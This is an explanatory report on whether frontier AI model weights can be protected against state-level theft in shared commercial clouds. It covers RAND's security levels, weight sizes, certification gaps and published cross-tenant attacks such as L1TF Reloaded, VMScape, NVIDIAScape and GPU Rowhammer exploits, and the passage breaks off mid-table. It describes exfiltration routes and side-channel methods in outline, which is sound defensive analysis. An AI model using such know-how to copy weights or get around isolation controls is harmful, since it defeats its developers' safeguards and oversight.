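# Whether frontier AI weights can be secured to the highest levels in shared commercial clouds

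## How a shared cloud works and where the weights are in it

AI companies train and run their most capable models on very large groups of specialized computers. They rent most of these computers, mainly from hyperscalers, a handful of very large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Hyperscalers' data centers are multi-tenant, meaning that many customers use the same buildings, networks and management software at once. A model stored there consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and the most capable states have the means and a motive to steal one. It is an open question whether a shared cloud can stop them or whether the weights need to be kept on machines isolated from those of other customers.

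Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a large stake in whether weights can be secured in shared clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers, along with deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the three cloud companies compete with it and could learn about its business from what it rents.

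### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications. The weights are the entries of those matrices. Training software has the model predict text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The result is a set of files, and nearly everything the developer spent went into producing them. Training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to a report on securing weights by RAND (2024), an American research organization. The same RAND report supplies the scale of security levels used throughout.

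A thief pays none of this. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the plan of how the matrices fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Many employees know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

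Stolen weights can't be revoked the way a stolen password can be changed, so noticing a theft a week later is of limited use. Account bans, filters and misuse logs run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is trained into the weights, but whoever holds the copy can train it out. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working toward protection against states, made this point in the talk *Security* and added that the owner also loses control over who uses the model and for what. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

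### How large the files are

The thief's main practical difficulty is the size of the files, which have to leave over a network or on a physical drive. RAND treats that size as making copying easier to detect or prevent. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the firmest figures come from models that anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded in July 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion weights and took up 1.56 terabytes. File size depends on how precisely each weight is stored. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot opened to download in November, also has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on a Chinese technology news site.

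Only estimates are available for the sizes of closed models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models about 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so one that answers correctly must have stored the fact, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per weight. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models of known size, with each tenfold increase in weights adding about 16 percentage points, and used it to estimate the closed models' sizes from their scores. The estimates are about 4.7 trillion weights for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

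Li's estimates have wide error bars. The 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion weights, and above one trillion the line is based on only two models of known size. Frequent refusals also lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, came out at an implausible 236 billion, which Li reads as a lower bound. The one outside check comes from Elon Musk, who told investors that Grok 5, then in training, would have 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each of the older models. Li's estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 trillion are lower, but well inside the stated range.

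A reasonable working figure for a frontier model in 2026 is therefore a few trillion weights, or roughly 2 to 10 terabytes depending on the number format. That is small for a data center, where a modest 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 5.6 terabytes in about 75 minutes.

### One set of weights in a rented cluster

When a lab is ready to offer a trained model to customers, the weight files start out in the cloud provider's storage service. The service spreads them over many drives and keeps duplicates, often in more than one building, so that no data is lost if hardware fails. As a result, a single copy in the lab's inventory is stored as several physical copies.

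The storage service encrypts the files before writing them. Typically one key encrypts the data, and a master key inside a separate key-management service encrypts that key. Someone who steals a drive gets only unreadable data. But the key-management service will unlock the data for any account or program with the right permission, so an attacker who takes over such an account does not need to break the encryption.

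When a serving machine starts up, it fetches the weights over the data center's network, usually through an encrypted connection. The weights arrive in host memory, the working memory of the machine's ordinary processor, where software decrypts them and rearranges them for the accelerators. These are the chips that do the heavy arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One chip cannot hold a frontier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and needs at least 8 accelerators at 4 bits per weight, or 30 at 16 bits, if each has 192 gigabytes of memory, a common size. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, but the cluster has to keep all 2.8 trillion loaded because the next token may need any of them.

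From then on, the weights mostly stay where they are while prompts come in and answers go out. RAND concludes from this that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a lab can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but they have to be decrypted in memory for an ordinary chip to compute with them. The blogger elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines) and the provider's administrative tools can all reach that memory, and so can anyone who takes over one of them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by processing data inside a hardware-protected area.

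Training leaves more copies of the weights behind. Something breaks regularly in a cluster of many thousands of chips, so the training software saves its state at intervals, as a checkpoint, to avoid starting again. A checkpoint contains the weights and usually the optimizer's records, which are running averages that steer each adjustment. With the widely used Adam method at 32-bit precision, these total 12 bytes per weight, or about 34 terabytes for a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Late checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model, and a thief can discard the optimizer's records and take only the weights. Researchers make further copies for testing and additional training. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back.

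A lab that uses several cloud suppliers repeats this arrangement with each one. Forlini describes how Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs in different clouds, which lowers its costs and its dependence on any one company. A model that runs in three clouds needs a copy of its weights in each. Each cloud has its own storage, keys and accounts, and each type of chip may need the weights in a different layout.

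### What the tenants share

The most familiar form of sharing is two tenants on one machine. The hypervisor gives each tenant a virtual machine and is supposed to keep each from reading the other's memory. Tenants also share the network's switches and cables, the equipment on which the storage and key services hold their files and keys, and the buildings' doors, power and cooling.

The control plane is the software that manages the whole cloud. It creates, changes and deletes machines, storage, networks, identities and keys. When a customer starts a server, the request goes to the control plane, which picks a machine and sets what it loads. This requires broad permissions over every tenant's resources. The provider's staff write and repair the software, and technicians replace failed parts in the data centers.

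A lab that trains a frontier model uses the full capacity of thousands of machines, so it rents whole machines. No other customer then shares its chips, and often none shares the network that connects the accelerators. The lab still shares the wider network, the storage and key services, the control plane, the staff and the buildings with other customers. The provider's software also remains on the machines, either as a hypervisor that serves only the lab or at least in the firmware and network cards that the provider manages and updates.

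Renting whole machines is one of four arrangements a lab can choose from. The table defines them and lists what the lab still shares with other customers under each.

| Arrangement | What it is | What the lab still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shared region | A provider's ordinary group of data centers, open to any customer and run by one set of management software | Machines, hypervisor, network, storage and key services, control plane, staff, buildings |
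| Dedicated hosts | Whole machines reserved for one customer inside a shared region | Network beyond the lab's own machines, storage and key services, control plane, staff, buildings |
| Dedicated site | A room, building or campus that holds one customer's machines but is still run through the provider's common management systems | Control plane and the services that depend on it, links to the provider's wider network, remote staff; also the building, if the site is only a room |
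| Isolated cluster | A dedicated site with its own management systems and no network path to the outside, or only a few narrow, hardware-limited ones | No running system; possibly staff, and the same suppliers of chips and software |

Some real contracts don't fit neatly into these categories. Anthropic has begun leasing capacity under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. A building with a single tenant is at least physically a dedicated site. It is an isolated cluster only if its management systems are also separate and it has almost no connections to the outside. Who owns the building doesn't determine whether it meets either condition.

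### Which attacker, which copy, which arrangement

Whether a cloud is secure enough for frontier weights depends on three things. The first is the attacker, because measures that defeat a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence service. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. SL5, the highest, means plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND mostly considers foreign states working in secret, and it cautions that a lab will have a much harder time in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations.

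How exposed the weights are depends partly on which copy is meant. A stored checkpoint can stay encrypted and untouched for months, while a serving copy sits decrypted in memory all day on a machine that accepts input from strangers. The hosting arrangement determines who else could reach the weights. People disagree most about whether a serving copy on dedicated hosts in a shared region can withstand an OC5 attacker and, if it cannot, how much separation would be enough.

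Every copy of a model's weights has to be secure, because all copies contain the same numbers, or nearly the same, and a thief can pick the easiest one to steal. If a lab keeps its master files in an isolated cluster but serves the model from an ordinary shared region, the model is only as secure as the shared region. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 ways of stealing weights, in the category of attacks that bypass the main security system. elsiejang1 applies the same reasoning to hardware, arguing that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

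The weights are at most as secure as their weakest copy, and somewhat less secure than that when there are several copies, because each one gives an attacker another chance. Suppose ten sites are equally secure and each has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The risks are not independent if the sites run through a single control plane, because one break-in there might give an attacker access to all of them.

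A lab can delete old checkpoints and take weights off laptops for little money compared with the price of a new data center, but it has to keep the copies that serve customers. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, and notes that this limits how far a lab can isolate them. The least secure copy of a model offered to the public is therefore likely to be one that the lab needs for serving customers.

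## What the security levels require of a cloud host

RAND's five classes of attacker differ in the people, time, money and existing resources behind an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same classes but extends the scale from weights to the research ideas behind a model.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | What the attacker starts with | Level meant to stop it |
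|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with sensitive access | Several months, up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure, or inside access | SL3 |
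| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, with the same state powers | SL5 |

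The budgets exclude what the attacker already owns. A state that has spent decades collecting software flaws and wiretaps can reuse them at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging an attack by what its tools would cost to buy. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and a single one can cost as much as 100 OC4 operations.

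A lab therefore needs SL5 only if some state would give its weights that kind of priority. Recent news makes this easier to believe. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). American authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to the Israeli news site ynet (*חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). Still, a model that helps find such weaknesses would clearly be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

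### From attackers to lists of measures

RAND defines the top security levels in weaker terms. An SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

A lab can't test itself against such a definition, because it can't hire 1,000 specialists to attack it for several years. RAND therefore gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it considers the minimum. The lists are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3. They apply wherever a lab uses a model, including in training, research and the public service.

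To draw up the lists, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They helped RAND score 38 methods of stealing weights, on a scale of 1 to 5 for each attacker class, by how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. As a rule, RAND lists a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals has no reason to defend against those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that other defenses remain when one fails.

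### What the lists mean for a cloud

An ordinary shared cloud region is good enough for SL1 and SL2. For the physical security of weights at SL1, RAND lists only the use of cloud providers' data centers. It also advises labs at this level to rely on existing security products, because homemade ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. At SL2, the lab must keep weights on servers rather than laptops, hold all its keys in a key-management system and review its suppliers' security. The data center needs guards, restricted entry and a visitor log. Large cloud providers do these things routinely, and RAND doesn't require separating one tenant's machines from another's at either level.

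RAND first requires separation at SL3, where it lists dedicated devices for the weights and for the data that secures them. On a plain reading, that rules out a machine whose hypervisor also runs another customer's work, so the lab needs at least dedicated hosts. RAND also lists a "secure cloud network (if applicable)", which means it still considers a cloud acceptable at this level.

Frontier labs already rent whole machines for their accelerators, but the SL3 requirement for dedicated hardware also applies to stored copies of the weights and to keys, which are normally on shared equipment. A lab could therefore have thousands of machines to itself and still fail the requirement because it keeps its checkpoints in the provider's ordinary storage service.

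The other theme of SL3 is giving an attacker fewer ways in. RAND wants the software that touches the weights to offer only a few simple functions and to use as little outside code as possible. That fits poorly with a general-purpose cloud, which offers customers many services. RAND also wants frequent searches of the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and suppliers whose security matches the lab's. In a rented building the provider has to do the searches, so the lab needs a contract that requires them and some way to check that they happen.

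At SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. The critical protections have to be built into hardware, which RAND says may require changes to how data centers are set up. The main additions are:

- isolated storage for the weights, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave
- specialized hardware at every connection to the outside
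- confidential computing, where it is available
- protection against eavesdropping and against the simplest ways of reading data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- a ban on other devices near the machines
- a source-code audit of the hardware used

Several of these requirements apply to the space around the machines. Dedicated hosts would have trouble meeting them in a hall where technicians bring in laptops and spare parts for other customers' racks. A dedicated site could meet them if the provider agreed to run it differently from its other buildings. The audit is difficult in any rented facility because the code in the chips and network cards belongs to the provider and its suppliers. RAND also calls for preventing third-party access, and on a strict reading the cloud provider's staff are third parties to the lab.

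For SL5, RAND wants the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and the hardware disables most forms of communication. Software and hardware come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. Security takes clear priority over availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the live service. This would be a large change for cloud providers, which sell availability and whose engineers commonly diagnose and repair faults remotely.

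The exception for production use matters because it covers the copies that serve customers. For these, RAND proposes a device that does not yet exist, modeled on the hardware security module, which holds a secret key and uses it on request but has no function for exporting it. The equivalent for a model would take in prompts and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it.

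Since then, RAND has published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that serve trained models, and an industry group called the SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard. A shared cloud region clearly fails the SL5 benchmark for stored weights. For a copy used to serve the model, the benchmark rules out ordinary cloud machines but doesn't specify who must own the building.

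RAND also calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A shared cloud has the most difficulty making the layers independent. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the attacker will get through two independent layers 9% of the time, four about 0.8% of the time and eight less than 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker takes over a management system that controls every layer. The overall chance becomes about 1.8% with four layers and 1.0% with eight. Adding more layers can't bring it below 1%. Storage permissions, network rules and encryption keys therefore count as a single defense against an attacker who controls the software that administers all three.

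### How much weight the benchmarks can bear

RAND intends the lists to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists summarize the opinions of experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attack methods. RAND describes the resulting scores as a conceptual center of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and it invites corrections.

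The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

Isolated clusters make the decisive difference only if top-priority operations (OC5) can get through a good shared cloud but not through a much smaller set of connections. The SL5 benchmark assumes this, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. If the SL3 measures stop everyone, a lab can keep its weights on dedicated machines in a well-run cloud and spend the rest of its money elsewhere. If nothing hinders OC5, isolation is expensive and still fails against the attacker it was built for, although it may stop less capable ones.

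The experts disagreed on some narrower questions that directly affect the choice of host. They gave very different estimates of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets through traces such as timing or emissions. They also disagreed about whether attackers have large supplies of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Both threats matter more when strangers share the equipment. The experts argued heatedly about output caps, which some considered very useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorized access to the weights, and others found this unnecessary or unworkable.

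Two measures had overwhelming support among the experts, and neither requires a separate building. The first was modern, well-implemented security foundations, such as central access control and good monitoring, which many experts stressed independently. This favors hyperscalers, which have had years to build such systems, and should caution any lab that plans to leave them for a new site of its own. The second was confidential computing, which the experts favored as the next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production.

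RAND gives several reasons its scores may understate the threat. Public cases are only a subset of real attacks, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Capable states also develop methods years before anyone else discovers them. These are good reasons for caution about SL4 and SL5, but they don't show which extra measures would help, and the experts disagreed about that too.

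### What existing certificates cover

Cloud providers already hold many security certificates. The most relevant is FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's program for approving commercial cloud services. It covers unclassified systems whose compromise could do severe harm. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes FedRAMP High as one of about 40 measures added at that level. A provider with the certificate has met that measure and probably parts of others, but it has not shown that it limits output in hardware, isolates the storage of weights or shields its machines against eavesdropping. The certificate also does not imply separation, since the program exists to approve services that many customers use.

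RAND uses other government rules in the same way, each as one entry in a longer list of requirements. At SL3 it asks for the measures in SP 800-171, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. At SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to that given to highly compartmented top-secret information.

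The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, examined how well common standards fit AI data centers in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The standards included NIST's main catalogs of security controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. FAI found that none of the most widely used standards was designed with AI training in mind. In its view, many of their controls still apply, but some of their assumptions about how a data center works do not hold.

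One assumption behind the standards is that dangerous traffic crosses the boundary between the data center and the outside, where security equipment can inspect it. But in a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators. FAI points out that this network lacks the inspection points the standards rely on, and that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume. Responding to an attack is also harder, because shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

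Management systems are another gap. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and reconfigure the server remotely. FAI warns that an attacker who breaks into these controllers, or into the software that assigns work and updates firmware, can spread across a whole cluster. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, and outside classified facilities they rarely recommend enough protection against emissions that leak information. RAND calls for that protection from SL4 onward.

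FAI's analysis covers data centers with one owner and one tenant, used only for training. The standards fall short even there, so a lab doesn't solve the problem just by moving to its own building. FAI didn't analyze shared clouds, but it says the problem becomes more complex with other forms of ownership and other uses, such as serving models. A shared cloud that serves a model has both complications, so the gaps there are probably at least as large. Until a dedicated standard exists, FAI recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for accelerators, checkpoints and management networks.

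NIST has begun work on guidance for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which NIST published in July as draft SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management. The draft is a first analysis in preparation for later guidelines, so no provider can yet be certified against it.

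The scope is also narrower than the title suggests. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Most of what RAND adds at SL4 and SL5 concerns those subjects. The draft also describes a facility with extensive outside connections. Its storage systems bring in training data from elsewhere and may share models with external parties, and the systems that answer questions look up company documents and live databases as they work. This accurately describes commercial AI, but RAND envisions a completely isolated network for SL5. A provider could therefore follow good guidance for a connected facility and still be unable to reach SL5.

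### Where the labs stand now

The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper based this on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

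That objection has some force, since an outside reviewer can't see many of the measures on the lists. But Anthropic's own statements support a similar assessment. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders and states that combine several new zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis on Substack, likewise puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Given Anthropic's admission, the general assessment is fairly reliable even if the exact rating isn't.

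The ratings apply to whole companies, including their offices, employees and suppliers, so they don't show that the cloud is the weak point. Rosen's proposed remedies extend well beyond hosting. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* lists them: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. Only the first mainly concerns where the computers are and how they connect. Rosen expects such measures to slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do more.

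Attackers with far fewer resources than a state have already broken into the labs. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an intruder reached OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It also reports that an unauthorized group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access.

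None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. RAND counts two leaks, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, but in both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders. It is unknown whether a state has secretly copied a closed model's weights. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has, because copying leaves the original files in place and, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

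## Attacks by other customers on shared hardware

A shared region accepts almost anyone as a customer, so an attacker can try to reach a target by renting a virtual machine on the same physical computer. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues showed this was practical by placing their own virtual machine on the same computer as a chosen target in a public cloud. *Repttack* (2021) describes a later method that exploits the cloud's scheduler, the software that decides which machine runs what. An attacker who achieves this co-residency still has to get past the hypervisor, or find a way around it, to gain access to the target.

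### How a provider keeps tenants apart

A hypervisor divides up the machine and handles requests that a virtual machine can't carry out alone, such as reading a disk or sending data over the network. On a traditional host, the software that handles these requests runs on the same processor as the tenants' work. It is large and takes input from every tenant, so it is a good place for attackers to look for bugs.

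Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published the most detailed account of how to reduce this risk. Its Nitro system moves network and storage work onto separate cards, leaving only a small hypervisor on the main processor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes these cards as plugged into the main board but logically isolated from it, with their own private network.

For most types of virtual machine, that hypervisor reserves whole processor cores and a fixed block of memory for one tenant, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. With rare exceptions, tenants don't share a core's own caches, the small, fast memories that most side-channel attacks have targeted. Some sizes of virtual machine share parts of a larger cache, though not at the same time. Virtual machines of the cheap "burstable" types may also take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears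 the core's state at each switch.

In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component with mathematical proofs that it keeps virtual machines apart. AWS states that the proofs cover the calls that start, run and remove a virtual machine, and that they assume correct hardware and a correct compiler. The proofs are strong evidence against mistakes in the code they cover, but offer much less assurance against a processor that leaks data, which would violate the hardware assumption.

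Most of this is AWS's description of its own product. AWS (2026) also cites a 2023 review in which NCC Group, a security firm, affirmed AWS's claims about Nitro.

### Escapes through software flaws

In an escape, a program uses a software flaw to break out of its virtual machine. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud vulnerabilities, describes two such flaws in QEMU, an open-source program that imitates hardware for virtual machines. One was in its imitation of a graphics card and the other in its imitation of a network card. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor can reach every virtual machine on the host and copy memory at full speed. For a lab that shares machines, an unknown flaw of this kind is therefore the most direct threat to the weights themselves. RAND's experts disagreed about how many such flaws the top attackers hold.

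Many AI services separate their users with containers, which share one operating system and are therefore lighter than virtual machines but less strongly isolated. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs and is part of many commercial AI services. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a three-line exploit that gave a malicious container full administrative control of its host. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reported that Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking competition and that NVIDIA alerted its customers.

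The NVIDIAScape flaw let an attacker escape from a container into the operating system underneath. Services that run several customers' containers on one operating system were most at risk. A provider that puts each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine has a second boundary, which this flaw did not break.

### Leaks through the processor

An attacker may be able to steal data without breaking out of their own virtual machine. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in the caches, and another program can sometimes work out secret data from how long its own memory accesses take. Researchers have found many variants of this attack since 2018. Complete fixes slow processors down a great deal, so cloud providers have mostly blocked the known variants one by one.

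L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), an Intel flaw from 2018, exposes data in a core's innermost cache. Cloud providers responded by clearing that cache at certain moments and keeping different tenants off the same core. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether these defenses were enough in real clouds. They combined L1TF with a second weakness, a common code pattern in the hypervisor that developers had considered harmless by itself. This let them make the hypervisor bring another tenant's data into the cache, where L1TF could expose it. They disclosed the attack, L1TF Reloaded, in August 2025.

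On Google Cloud, the attack leaked about one byte per second, and roughly half of those bytes were wrong. It still recovered a web server's private encryption key from a neighboring virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. Heavy activity by other virtual machines made no significant difference.

AWS had also deployed vulnerable processors, but the team got only the host's own data there, such as the fact that two target machines existed, because AWS keeps tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's reach. This is good outside evidence for AWS's account of Nitro, although the team did not check every place tenant data might remain, such as input and output buffers.

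Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud program had ever awarded, and added a similar memory separation on the affected processors. Google and AWS both patched the code pattern. AWS, which had sponsored part of the work, said the attack did not affect the guest data of customers on Nitro, according to CyberScoop. Both companies' monitoring systems missed several months of testing, so a lab can't rely on its provider to notice an attack like this.

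L1TF Reloaded works only on older Intel processors. Hertogh and colleagues estimate that these processors may still run 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based types of general-purpose virtual machine and 4 of Google's 20. The researchers themselves placed the attacker and target on the same host, so the experiments don't show how hard it is for an attacker to get onto the same host as another customer.

Newer processors have related problems. In 2025, four researchers at ETH Zurich developed an attack called VMScape (TechRadar, *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*). On an AMD Zen 4 host, it read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second, according to an abstract on Semiconductor Engineering. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the team extracted disk-encryption keys in about 18 minutes.

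The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen series and several Intel generations, including some recent ones, as affected. Linux now clears the processor's stored branch predictions after a virtual machine has run and before programs such as QEMU resume. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can stop the attack and that Intel worked with Linux engineers to apply them. The demonstration used a standard open-source hypervisor setup, but a provider that has moved device work to separate hardware, as AWS has, should expose less data to such an attack.

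### Attacks on shared GPUs

When a model is in service, its weights are mostly in accelerator memory, which the processor attacks described above don't read. Since 2025 a group at the University of Toronto has shown that some GPUs are vulnerable to Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

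*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000 workstation card. The attack let one user of a shared card corrupt another user's model and ruin its accuracy, but not read it. NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits (The Hacker News, 2025).

The next attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), could read data from a GPU's memory. It flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of the memory a program may use, and in less than 20 seconds an ordinary program gained access to everything on the card. The program could copy 2 megabytes in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, which was fast enough to catch private keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the keys stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The team also leaked weights from a running language model and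 then took over the host computer.

GPUBreach required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. That was the default for A6000 and A4000 cards at two cloud providers the team checked, because ECC takes up some memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Google paid a bounty of $600, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

Turning on ECC no longer fully protects GPUs against Rowhammer attacks. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to about 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the best earlier GPU attack. ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three can go undetected. Even when the GPU detected an error, it took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which was long enough for the attack to take over some hosts. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack took less than two minutes after about four days of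 preparation. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

These results don't transfer directly to a frontier lab. All the vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, which is found in workstations, while the server accelerators that run large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues found no flips on the one HBM card they tried or on newer GDDR6 cards. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had tuned the attack to one generation of GPUs. As Lin and colleagues point out in *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including its Hopper and Blackwell server chips.

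### Why keys are a likelier target than weights

The attacks differ widely in speed. The table shows how long each would take just to read a 32-byte encryption key, one terabyte of weights, and the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits per weight. The GPUBreach row uses the team's finding that copying a full 48-gigabyte card takes more than 10 seconds, so the sustained rate is below about 5 gigabytes per second.

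| Attack and rate | 32-byte key | 1 terabyte | 5.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
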